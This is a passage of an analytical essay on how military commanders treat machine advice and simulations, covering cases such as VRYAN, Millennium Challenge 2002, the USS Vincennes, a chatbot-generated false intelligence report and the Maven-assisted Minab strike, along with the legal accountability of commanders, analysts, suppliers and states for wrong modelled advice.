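Some researchers think people worry too much about officers trusting machines and too little about officers distrusting them. Kahn and colleagues note that people usually judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action, even when the results are equally bad. Following bad advice is a visible mistake, but nobody may notice when an officer ignores good advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct information from the ship's own combat system. RUSI, a London defence think tank, argues more broadly in a paper on trust in AI that too many people still do military tasks that "technology can do better and faster".

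The Air Force's third DASH experiment is the best evidence for this argument in planning. The Air Force Test Center reports that seven software teams, six from companies and one from an Air Force laboratory in Las Vegas, worked with American, Canadian and British operators. The best tool's plans were viable about twice as often as the human planners', so a commander who used the staff's plans instead would have roughly halved the chance of getting a viable one.

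The number of mistakes also depends on how often the software is right. Suppose a commander and the software disagree 100 times, and the software is right in 80 of them. If the commander behaves roughly as the cadets did in the corrected figures, rejecting half of the right advice and accepting a tenth of the wrong advice, the commander makes 40 mistakes by rejecting good advice and two by accepting bad advice. At those rates, rejecting good advice causes more mistakes than accepting bad advice whenever the software is right in more than one in six disagreements.

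Some mistakes can do much more harm than others. In this example, each wrongly accepted recommendation would have to do 20 times as much harm as each wrongly rejected one for the totals to match. The battalion's ratio for vehicles is far lower. Wrongly rejecting Forest loses five extra vehicles if the enemy only holds the junction, and wrongly accepting it loses four extra if an ambush is waiting. But the ambush also makes the battalion miss its deadline, and if the rest of the brigade is counting on the junction, wrongly accepting Forest could easily do 20 times as much harm as wrongly rejecting it.

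The argument is weakest in assuming that the software is right in 80 disagreements out of 100. That assumption may hold for well-tested estimates of fuel and travel time, and a staff that keeps overruling those is probably making the larger error. But a commander who discounts an untested forecast of losses may be well calibrated. The DASH result falls between these cases because it shows that the plans met a test of viability in one scenario, but not that their predictions would come true in battle.

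People may also trust some machine outputs too much and others too little. Lushenko cites research in which people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. A staff could accept a simulated loss figure that nobody has tested and argue for an hour about a fuel estimate that is almost certainly right. The staff's average trust in machines would look healthy, even though it trusted the wrong outputs.

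### A wrong simulation for an experienced staff

None of these studies gave experienced officers a plausible but wrong simulation result and recorded what they did with it. Such an experiment would not need new technology. Researchers could give two groups of staffs the battalion's mission and a file of reports, including a two-day-old patrol report of standing water on the logging track. One group would plan without a simulation. The other would receive a simulation run based on dry ground, which shows Forest taking the junction in eight hours with four vehicles lost. If more staffs in the second group chose Forest, the difference would measure how far the wrong result had misled them.

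Other versions of the experiment could answer the remaining questions. In one, a logistics officer would present the same wrong figures as a personal estimate. If these misled staffs as often as the simulation did, the problem would be how staffs treat estimates in general, as defenders of the first view might expect. In another, the simulation would correctly show the track as dry, and researchers would count the staffs that rejected it without good reason. They could also show some staffs a series of accurate forecasts beforehand, to see whether a good record makes people careless. To test for errors of omission, researchers could leave the ambush out of the simulation and note which staffs still scouted the track.

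Experience could make officers more or less likely to question machine advice. Those who have driven heavy vehicles down forest tracks may see at once that eight hours is too short, but they have also spent years accepting estimates they had no time to check. Seehuus and colleagues warn that the feedback they received came from novices and that experienced planners might think differently.

The main obstacle is that the experiment would need many people, because each staff makes only one decision. Suppose that 30 per cent of staffs would choose Forest without a simulation and that the wrong result raised this to 60 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 40 staffs in each of the two groups. With three officers to a staff, that is 240 people, about as many as took the West Point survey, but each would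 be needed for several hours instead of 12 minutes. The Norwegian trial had 17 groups. A staff college could reach the total by repeating the exercise with several classes.

Researchers would have to record the discussions as well as the final choices. A staff that notices the report of standing water, sends engineers ahead to lay matting and then takes the track has chosen Forest for its own reasons.

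## What happened when commanders had machine advice

No one has run that experiment, so the closest evidence comes from real operations and large exercises. These involved experienced people under real pressure, but nobody varied the advice while holding everything else constant, and several accounts rely on unnamed officials. Only two of the best-known cases, a Soviet strategic model and an American exercise, involve prediction or simulation. The others involve a ship's radar, a chatbot and targeting software, and they help show how staffs treat a machine's output when they have little time to question it.

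### A Soviet score for relative strength

In the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence and security service, ran a computer program called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described it in a secret 1990 review, which the US government later declassified. The KGB wanted an objective measure of the "correlation of forces" between the superpowers. The program would warn Soviet leaders if their relative strength fell so low that they might have to consider attacking first.

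Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes the review's statement that the Soviets were "highly dependent on a computer model" during the war scare of those years. The model, VRYAN, combined more than 40,000 weighted elements into one score that rated Soviet strength against an American level fixed at 100. Its designers reportedly regarded 60 as safe and anything under 40 as dangerous, and by 1984 the Soviet score had reportedly fallen to 45.

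Such a score has the same weakness as the battalion's ranked list of plans. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the Soviet Union had 70 per cent of America's military strength and 30 per cent of its economic strength. If *m* is the weight on military strength, the score is 70*m* + 30(1 − *m*), or 30 + 40*m*. With three-quarters of the weight on military strength, the Soviet Union scores 60, which is safe. With one-quarter, it scores 40, on the edge of danger, though neither country has changed. No Soviet leader could have gone through 40,000 weights to see whether his score mainly reflected military or economic strength.

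Soviet leaders could compare some of the inputs, such as the number of American missiles, with other intelligence. They could not test whether a low score predicted an American attack, because no country had ever launched a surprise nuclear attack on another nuclear power.

The estimates seem to have mattered. According to *A Cold War Conundrum*, a 1997 CIA study, KGB analysts used a computer program, apparently this one, to conclude in early 1981 that the Soviet Union was in effect losing the Cold War. Soviet intelligence services went on alert the same year and began looking for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise attack. Officers ordered to look for such preparations will probably report some, so a low score could easily lead to more alarming evidence.

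How frightened the leaders really were is still disputed. According to the CIA study, genuine fear was closer to the truth than disinformation. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, has published documents suggesting that some Soviet leaders were "rattling their pots and pans" for political advantage, for instance to keep new American missiles out of Western Europe. If those leaders were exaggerating their fear, the program influenced them less than the 1990 review implies.

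A few top Soviet leaders would have decided whether to attack, and those leaders kept changing. Leonid Brezhnev died in 1982 and his successor, Yuri Andropov, in early 1984. The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* quotes the board's view that these successions held Soviet authority to release nuclear weapons "captive". The Soviet Union did not attack, even though the score was reportedly five points above the danger line.

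VRYAN supports the second view's claim about assumptions, since it gave Soviet leaders a figure for their own weakness that they had no good way to question. It is much weaker evidence that a machine nearly made the decision. The board reconstructed Soviet thinking from outside. The leaders also had other reasons to worry, including a new and hostile American administration, so the score may have quantified a fear they already had.

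### A simulated defeat that the organisers reversed

In Millennium Challenge 2002, the people in charge set aside a simulation's result. Congress had required the exercise, which took place in July and August 2002 and tested ideas about fast, information-rich warfare that U.S. Joint Forces Command was promoting. The command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes an exercise with more than 13,500 American service members at 25 locations, which combined live and computer-simulated forces in a single scenario.

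Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, led the Red force against the American Blue force. He attacked first and sent orders by old-fashioned methods that Blue could not intercept or jam. According to The National Interest's *19 Warships, Including a Navy Aircraft Carrier, Were 'Sunk' in 10 Minutes*, the attack destroyed a carrier strike group. The organisers then "refloated" the ships, restarted the exercise and restricted Red's tactics. Van Riper said they ordered Red to switch on its air-defence radars so that Blue could destroy them, and to hold fire as Blue's transport aircraft approached.

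The restart had a reasonable justification. Senior officers said at the time, in a report Dawn carried, that the exercise had to run through many missions to test 51 initiatives, and that both sides had operated under constraints. Thousands of live troops were waiting to practise landings and supply operations, and ending the exercise after its opening battle would have wasted most of the preparation.

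The simulated defeat could also have been wrong. In an invented example, Red fires 60 missiles and two hits sink a ship. If Blue's defences stop a share *d* of the missiles and the rest all hit, two to a ship, Blue loses 30(1 − *d*) ships. That is 18 ships if the defences stop 40 per cent of the missiles, nine at 70 per cent and three at 90 per cent. A commander who doubted the result could have asked for *d*, compared it with data from missile tests, and run the attack again with other values. Refloating the fleet let the exercise continue but did not show whether a real fleet would survive such an attack.

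The larger problem was that U.S. Joint Forces Command relied on the later results. Its spokesman, Captain John Carman, said the exercise had validated the major concepts, and that recommendations on doctrine, training and purchases would go to General Richard Myers, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. But the command acknowledged in its own report that controllers had eventually constrained Red's freedom of action so much that they scripted the outcome. Blue's victory after the restart was therefore no evidence that the concepts worked against an enemy who was trying to win.

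Van Riper made this objection in a memorandum dated 12 August, before the exercise ended or just after, titled *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). In its heading, he warned that limits on Red's free play could influence the evaluation of the concepts. He described his own assessments as subjective, and he was hardly neutral, because his best attack had just been cancelled. But he had also complained about an exercise the previous year. According to War on the Rocks, controllers in that exercise credited Blue with destroying Red missiles that the Blue commander had never located, on the assumption that future sensors would find them. The command then told Congress that the exercise had supported its concepts. When Van Riper protested, he was promised that 2002 would be "a free play and honest exercise".

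Millennium Challenge shows that people can refuse a simulation's answer, as the first view holds. But the organisers who decided which results counted had spent years on the concepts that Red's attack threatened. Experienced wargamers later advised sponsors not to umpire their own games because of this kind of conflict of interest. For Myers and members of Congress, the case looks closer to the second view, except that people did the filtering. Readers of the summary would need to know about the restart to judge what "validated" meant.

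### What the Vincennes' computers showed

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, took off from Bandar Abbas. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter. About seven minutes after takeoff, Captain Will Rogers ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board.

Kahn and colleagues use the case as an example of people ignoring a correct machine. Some retellings go further and claim that the ship's Aegis combat system identified the aircraft as civilian, but the official findings do not support that claim. Fogarty (1988), in *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, concluded from the ship's recordings that the aircraft was climbing steadily along a commercial air route and sending an ordinary civilian transponder code. Aegis tracked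 its position, speed and altitude, but the crew had to identify the aircraft themselves, and Aegis gave them no recommendation.

The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports that the crew thought the aircraft was flying at a fighter's speed and descending, possibly to attack, when it was flying slowly and climbing. An editorial in the same newspaper, *Tragedy Without Blame*, pointed out that the correct figures were on the ship's computer screens and that at least one other American ship nearby had interpreted the same information correctly.

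Rogers relied largely on what others told him. The large displays in front of him did not show altitude, so an operator had to read it from a smaller screen and call it out. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that the captain "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. Rogers could have asked someone to read the altitude again. He had a few minutes to do so, while guns were firing and the aircraft was not answering his radio warnings.

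The title of Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* summed up the early leaks from the inquiry. Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*, a later secondary source, makes the division between human and machine error less clear. When two ships track the same aircraft, their computers must use the same number for it. According to this account, the airliner began as track 4474 on the Vincennes. The system then switched it to 4131, the number that the frigate Sides was using, and gave 4474 to a US Navy jet far away. When Rogers asked about 4474, he was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet.

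If that account is right, a sailor read the screen correctly and the captain reasoned sensibly from the answer, but the software had changed what the question meant. Blaming the crew for misreading the data would leave out part of the cause. In either account, the crew did not consider and reject a machine's advice, so the case is poor evidence of algorithm aversion. Fogarty suggested that stress and an unconscious distortion of data may have played a major part. Once the crew expected an attack, they seem to have interpreted what they heard as evidence of one.

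The Vincennes incident supports the first view in that no one doubts Rogers made the decision. It also supports the second view's main claim, that the decision can depend on what happens to information before it reaches the commander. Defenders of simulations could fairly add that people introduced the error, and that a display showing "climbing" in large letters might have saved the airliner.

### A chatbot's error in a standard report

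In a September CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) described a near miss during the war with Iran that spring. A report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and commanders planned to stop the ship. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the underlying intelligence and found that the report was wrong.

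According to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*, which summarises CNN's account, an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public material with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

The second use may have done as much harm as the first. At least some people, having seen chatbots make mistakes, will have some doubt about a chatbot's answer on a screen. But a report in the usual format looks like the work of an analyst who has read the sources, so its readers have no reason to ask whether anyone did. The Norwegian cadets' briefing slide had a similar effect on a small scale.

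Even a fairly accurate tool can produce mostly false alarms when it searches for something rare. Suppose analysts ask a chatbot about 1,000 ships, one of which carries nuclear components. If the chatbot always recognises such a cargo but also wrongly reports one on 1 per cent of innocent ships, it will raise about 11 alarms, and only one will be real. A commander who knew this would want a second source before sending a boarding party. But no commander could calculate it from a single finished report that didn't mention the chatbot or the other 999 ships.

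This account relies entirely on CNN's unnamed sources. One called the report "entirely false" and another said it "almost started a war", which is a judgement about what China would have done. Neither the Pentagon nor the special operations command in the Pacific, where the intelligence originated, has commented. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* (2026) notes that CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* adds that it is not publicly known which checks the report went through before it reached the operation's planners, or whether the analyst realised the chatbot had got the cargo wrong.

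According to the available account, people still controlled the operation and used that control to stop it, as the first view would predict. But they had already committed aircraft based on a claim that no person had verified, and they checked it only near the end. It helped that someone could still access the original intelligence, and that a boarding takes much longer to prepare than a missile launch. More time would not have helped the planners if they could have seen only the formatted report.

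### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. US Central Command, which carried out the attack, was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines more than 150 data sources and helps staff select targets and coordinate strikes.

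Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances had divided the school from a neighbouring military compound by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and concluded that American forces had not done everything feasible to verify the target, a finding with possible legal consequences. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. In March, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) gave a death toll of at least 175, and the UN mission later counted 157.

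The early reports mentioned a "targeting error" and outdated intelligence but did not establish that Maven had nominated the school. The most detailed account since then is Bloomberg's, which the Los Angeles Times published in September as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on anonymous officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

These officials said that the military's main intelligence database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. Central Command staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it was among those Maven recommended for the first day. Preparing such lists used to take hours, and Maven had cut much of the work to several minutes. Some staff expected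 Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not explain why the staff expected this.

No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site. Central Command's team of such specialists had shrunk from ten people to one, and planners had also decided not to involve the team. Such reviews were routine but not required, and the officials did not know whether one would have caught the mistake.

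Palantir disputes that its product was to blame. The company told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence of a fault in its software. It has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the function has already caught some anomalies.

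Bloomberg's account still leaves Maven's role unclear, because a site can "emerge" from the software when an algorithm ranks it highly or when an officer picks it from a list on the screen. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) goes further, saying in its summary that Maven recommended the school site. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) is more cautious and stresses that nothing published shows an AI system deciding on its own to attack a school.

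Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that people keep final authority over what to strike and when. David Petraeus, a retired general who once held the same post, said in October that he believed a person made the final decision at Minab. They are probably right, but the public does not know who approved the target, whether that person saw a recent image of the site, or how long the review took. The inquiry could answer these questions. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, senior officials intended to withhold its report until after the November 2026 elections at the earliest, and it remained unpublished in late October.

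If the officials' account is accurate, the staff made an error of omission, which the West Point survey could not measure. They took the lack of a warning as a sign that somebody or something had checked; they did not weigh a false statement that the school was a barracks against other evidence and accept it. A run of correct entries encourages this assumption. If five out of 1,000 targets carry an outdated label, a reviewer who carefully examines the first 100 will more likely than not find no mistakes, and may reasonably begin to hurry.

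The checks were feasible. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If ten minutes with recent imagery is enough to notice a playground, checking 1,000 sites takes about 167 hours, or roughly two long days for ten people. The demand for an overwhelming first blow shortened the time for such checks, and the staff cuts removed some of the people who might have done them. Political leaders and senior officials made both decisions, neither of which required software.

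Maven's defenders can also point out that the wrong label was years older than the war. A staff working by hand from the same database might have put the same compound on its list. The software may have made the error harder to catch by speeding up the steps where people used to look at each target, and by seeming to offer a check that it did not perform. Minab therefore partly supports the second view. The commander's choice depended on a label in a database, but the label came from people, and the public evidence does not show how much Maven's ranking affected the choice.

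The main dispute about Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza, is also about how long reviews took. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers put the system's error rate at about one in ten. The Israeli military replied that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Some officers could still have spent only 20 seconds on a target despite that rule. Such a brief review would make human approval a formality, but neither side has published records of review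 times, so it is unclear how often this happened.

### Missing information and missing cases

In most of these cases, somebody already had the information that would have corrected the mistake. Sides was tracking a climbing airliner. An analyst had recorded the changes at Minab seven years before the strike. The intelligence behind the report on the Chinese ship contradicted the report. The commanders had about the same formal power to refuse in every case, but the contrary evidence reached them in time only in the case of the Chinese ship. Their formal power therefore doesn't explain much about which decisions went wrong.

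People share the blame for these failures. Tired sailors garbled the data on the Vincennes, and the organisers of Millennium Challenge overruled a result they might have learned from. An army without decision-support software would still have outdated databases and officers who tell their superiors what they expect to hear. The chatbot is the only machine here that clearly introduced a falsehood itself, and that account depends on anonymous sources.

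These are also the cases that became public, mostly because people died or nearly did. If two armies each made 10,000 decisions with machine advice, the advice might cause five disasters in each army but prevent fifty in the first and none in the second. Newspapers would report five disasters from each, because they don't cover the schools that a warning keeps off a target list. Without a count of ordinary uses, nobody can work out how often machine advice misleads commanders, or whether they would have done better without it.

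Selective reporting also works in the other direction, because armed forces and companies announce the trials in which their tools did well and classify or ignore many of the rest. The public knows about the Chinese ship only because several people talked to CNN. There may be many more such reports, or this may have been the only one.

Bad forecasts are especially unlikely to be discovered. If a battalion takes a logging track because a simulation predicted it would lose four vehicles, and it loses nine, the staff can blame the weather, the enemy or bad luck. Targeting mistakes are easier to spot, since anyone with a satellite image can see that a compound contains a playground.

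## Who answers when the modelled advice was wrong

Targeting mistakes are also the mistakes the law regulates most closely. If the force loses more vehicles under Forest than the simulation predicted, the commander may be removed, but no international court will get involved, because the laws of war barely regulate the risks commanders take with their own soldiers. If a wrong estimate leads to civilian deaths, prosecutors, superiors, other governments and legislators can all demand answers, and they apply different tests.

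### Criminal, disciplinary, state and political accountability

Criminal accountability falls on individuals. A prosecutor must prove that a particular person committed a defined crime, usually with a guilty state of mind, before a court can imprison them. Disciplinary accountability also falls on individuals, but superiors can reprimand an officer or remove them from command for carelessness alone. A state answers to other states for what its forces do, and may owe compensation even if none of its soldiers committed a crime. Political accountability does not require a breach of law, since legislators can cut a budget and voters can remove a government for any reason.

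In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which they had mistaken for a building held by the Taliban, and killed 42 people. The US military concluded that some of its personnel had broken the law of armed conflict, but that nobody had committed a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. It took disciplinary or administrative action against 16 people, including a general, and paid money to victims' families. President Obama apologised, but nobody stood trial.

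American officials usually answer questions about AI by pointing to the people who use it. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in the spring of 2026. But Lyngaas (2026) points out in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the law makes commanders responsible for targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the process they may use AI. A commander's legal position therefore depends on general rules that lawyers wrote with human staffs in mind.

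### What the law requires before an attack

The main rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and tactics that limit harm to civilians, and must not attack if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

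"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. A commander with an idle drone and two hours to spare can check much more than one whose troops are under fire. The ICRC considers that a commander who relies on one system's output alone to decide whether a target is lawful is unlikely to meet the duty, because commanders have to assess information from all available sources.

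Breaking Article 57 is not automatically a crime. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a person is normally guilty only if they acted with intent and knowledge. For a consequence such as a death, the person must have meant to cause it or known that it would happen in the ordinary course of events. The Statute's rule on disproportionate attacks also requires the attacker to know that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive.

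Carelessness does not meet this standard. On most readings, neither does recklessness, which means seeing a risk and taking it anyway. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, so the answer can depend on which court hears the case. The United States, Israel and Iran do not belong to the International Criminal Court.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes commanders criminally liable when their forces commit crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish. It doesn't make them liable for everything that goes wrong under their command, as people sometimes assume. Bad advice from a machine isn't a crime by a subordinate, and if nobody in the headquarters had a guilty mind, there is no crime for the commander to have prevented.

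### Judging a commander without hindsight

In late 1944 General Lothar Rendulic commanded German forces retreating through northern Norway. He expected a Soviet army to pursue them, so his troops forced out most of the population and destroyed houses, roads and harbours across a huge area. The Soviet forces did not follow. An American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted Rendulic on other charges in 1948 but acquitted him on this one. It thought he might have been wrong about the danger but could honestly have believed in it, given the facts as they appeared to him.

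Lawyers derive the Rendulic rule from this judgment, and under it they assess a commander's decision on the information reasonably available at the time, not on what came to light afterwards. If a simulation predicted few civilian deaths and the commander had good grounds to believe it, a higher death toll does not by itself make the decision unlawful.

The word "reasonably" limits this protection. The Yugoslavia tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information. By that standard, a commander who declined to ask how old a figure was cannot use it as a defence. The rule applies only to the person who decides, so it does not excuse an analyst who supplied a bad figure or an official who bought a bad model.

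### When reliance is reasonable

Relying on a model is easiest to defend when someone has validated it for the kind of strike being planned, its inputs are recent, no other report contradicts it, and a further check would use up valuable time. A blast estimate for a warehouse in open country could meet all these conditions. An estimate from the same program for a crowded city might meet none of them, although the screen would look the same.

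Ignoring a model could also become unreasonable. The ICRC accepts that decision-support systems may help commanders assess the available information, provided that designers and users do their work properly. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025) argues that AI is making the law of targeting more mechanical and more objective. If so, courts might eventually compare a commander's estimate with the one a good model would have given. Precision weapons are a rough precedent. Most lawyers deny that armies must always use them, but a commander who has one available and chooses a much cruder bomb may have to explain why.

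The case for a duty to heed a model's predictions is much stronger when the model warns of harm than when it reassures. Suppose a well-tested model predicts 30 civilian deaths and the commander attacks anyway, trusting a gut feeling that only three will die. A prosecutor could use the prediction as evidence that the commander knew what would happen. A commander who distrusts a prediction of three deaths and calls off the strike has broken no rule on protecting civilians, even if the prediction was right.

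A duty to use a model would also require evidence that using it protects civilians, and that evidence is thin. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no sign that early American experiments with AI targeting in Somalia reduced harm. Harm rose in the period he studied, though this does not show that the software caused the rise. Treating the model's number as the legal answer is a further danger. Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, argues that over-reliance on computational models can displace the contextual judgement that proportionality requires. Whether three deaths are excessive depends on what the attack would achieve, which a casualty estimate does not measure.

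### Three deaths predicted, thirty caused

Suppose the enemy company has its command post in a workshop near the road junction. Before approving an air strike on the workshop, the commander looks at a model's estimate that three civilians will die. The model multiplies the 12 people its database lists near the target by a 25 per cent chance that the blast kills each of them.

Displaced families had moved into the neighbouring houses eight days earlier, after the last update. The houses now hold 120 people, and the strike kills 30 of them. The blast calculation was correct, but the population figure was too low by a factor of ten. In this example, three deaths would have been proportionate to the value of the command post, and 30 would have been clearly excessive.

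**The commander** expected three deaths and did not know the harm would be clearly excessive, so probably committed no war crime. Whether the attack broke Article 57 depends on what the commander could have checked. If a drone was circling overhead and the command post was unlikely to move, checking the houses was feasible, and laundry hanging from every window might have been enough to stop the strike. Superiors could discipline the commander for failing to check. If the staff had mentioned the families and the commander approved the strike because the screen still showed three deaths, the model's figure would be a poor defence.

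**The analyst** may have had the missing fact. If an aid agency told the headquarters about the families six days before the strike and the analyst forgot to enter them, that carelessness could lead to a reprimand but not a war crimes trial. If instead the analyst knew that 120 people were there and kept the old figure so that the commander would approve the strike, the analyst could be guilty of a crime even though the commander was not. Article 28 could apply only in this second case, if the commander should have known what the analyst was doing and failed to stop it.

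**The officer who accredited the model** approved it for estimating civilian deaths. The tests probably focused on the blast. If the officer approved the model only for use with population data less than a week old, and the staff ignored this limit, the officer did the job properly. If the approval set no limit, or the software did not display the date of its data, the officer let a misleading tool into service. A superior could discipline the officer for that, but the approval may be years old by the time of the strike, and an inquiry that begins with the strike may never examine it.

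**The supplier** can say that the program did what the contract specified and that the customer supplied the data. Palantir made a similar point about Minab. The state could sue over a defect or stop buying from the company. Victims would have more trouble, at least in the United States. Families of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the US government and companies that helped build the Aegis system, but an American appeals court dismissed the case in 1992. American law bars suits against the government over combat, and the court gave the contractors similar protection.

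The state is responsible for the whole headquarters. It cannot excuse itself by saying that the analyst knew about the families and the commander didn't, because both were acting for it. But it is not liable for every mistake, and it may have broken no rule if no feasible check would have found the families. A state can also pay compensation without accepting legal responsibility, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Flight 655.

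A state's responsibility is separate from an individual's guilt. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the UN mission that examined Minab found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. That finding is about a country, so a criminal court would still have to identify a person and prove what he or she knew.

The state may also be the only party able to see a pattern in the errors. Suppose its forces carry out 1,000 strikes, each predicted to kill three people, and old data makes 2 per cent of the predictions ten times too low. In those 20 strikes, 600 people die instead of 60. Each of the 20 commanders might reasonably have trusted a model that was right 98 times out of 100. A headquarters that knew about the 2 per cent and did nothing to update the data would find it much harder to claim that it had done everything feasible.

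### The responsibility gap

In the first version of this case, 30 people die and no one commits a crime. Some philosophers think that machines make such outcomes unavoidable. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can control and foresee it, and that its makers and users can do neither once it learns from experience and changes its own rules. He concluded that people must either stop using such machines or accept harms for which nobody can justly be blamed. He called this the responsibility gap.

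Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. Suppose one of them deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. It seems unfair to blame the programmers if they warned that they could not predict what it would do, or to blame the officer who sent it if that officer did not order it to bomb them. Punishing the machine would be pointless. Sparrow thought that armies may fight only if somebody can answer for the deaths they cause, so he concluded that they should not use such weapons.

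The best reply is that people can be responsible for using something they know is unpredictable. An owner who lets a vicious dog loose in a playground is responsible if it bites a child, even though the owner couldn't predict which one. Bo (2025), an international lawyer replying to a defender of autonomous weapons, similarly disputes that there will always be gaps in accountability for mistakes in war. This argument is weaker if the users had good reason to think the machine was safe, but then it is also less clear that anyone deserves blame.

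Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, doubt that decision support avoids Sparrow's problem just because a person approves the attack. They examined Israel's reported use of such systems after October 2023 and argue that tools regarded as mere aids now help to identify, select and nominate targets. This could limit or even exclude people's involvement in decisions with legal consequences, while speed, system errors and cognitive bias distort oversight and accountability. Their case study relies on reported uses, so it identifies a danger without measuring how often it occurs.

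If they are right, the commander in the hypothetical might sign the approval without making the judgement that Article 57 requires. The ICRC insists that no one can transfer legal responsibility to a machine, but intent and knowledge would be harder to prove, because the commander knew very little and the people who knew more did not make the decision. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* uses the term "distributed agency" for this kind of arrangement, in which many people and connected systems share in a decision.

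A headquarters that kept its records on index cards could also have lost the aid agency's message. Software did not create the gap in the criminal law, which is partly deliberate because legislators did not want to imprison soldiers for honest mistakes. But software can widen the gap if more decisions depend on facts that no single person has seen.

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, describe a "dangerous accountability chasm" and want courts to adapt command responsibility and accessory liability to decision-support systems. They prefer this to strict liability, which would not require prosecutors to prove a guilty mind. Their approach keeps a link between punishment and fault, but judges could not extend these doctrines very far by themselves. The Rome Statute requires them to interpret crimes narrowly and resolve doubts in favour of the accused,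 and Article 28 refers to crimes by "forces". Member states would probably have to amend the treaty to cover bad advice from a program.

### Blame for the nearest operator

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries instead that the wrong person will take the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human operator can become a "moral crumple zone" who absorbs the blame and protects the system and its makers. One of her examples is the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic, and control returned to pilots who had little practice flying by hand in such conditions. Much of the public discussion then focused on the pilots' mistakes.

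In the hypothetical, the analyst is the most likely crumple zone. An inquiry will quickly find the message the analyst forgot to enter, and "human error" makes a short, plausible headline. It may take much longer to ask why one omission could multiply the death toll by ten, or why the screen showed no date.

A defender of the military system can reply that some operators really are at fault. The analyst had six days to enter the message, and doing so was the analyst's job. Commanders also accept responsibility in advance and have the power to refuse the advice, whereas Elish's pilots had no such power over the design of their aircraft. The prospect of blame gives analysts and commanders a reason to check. But blaming a commander is fair only if he or she could have used that power, for example by asking for the date of the data. Blaming a commander who had 20 seconds and no way to see the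 date would punish him or her for the designers' choice.

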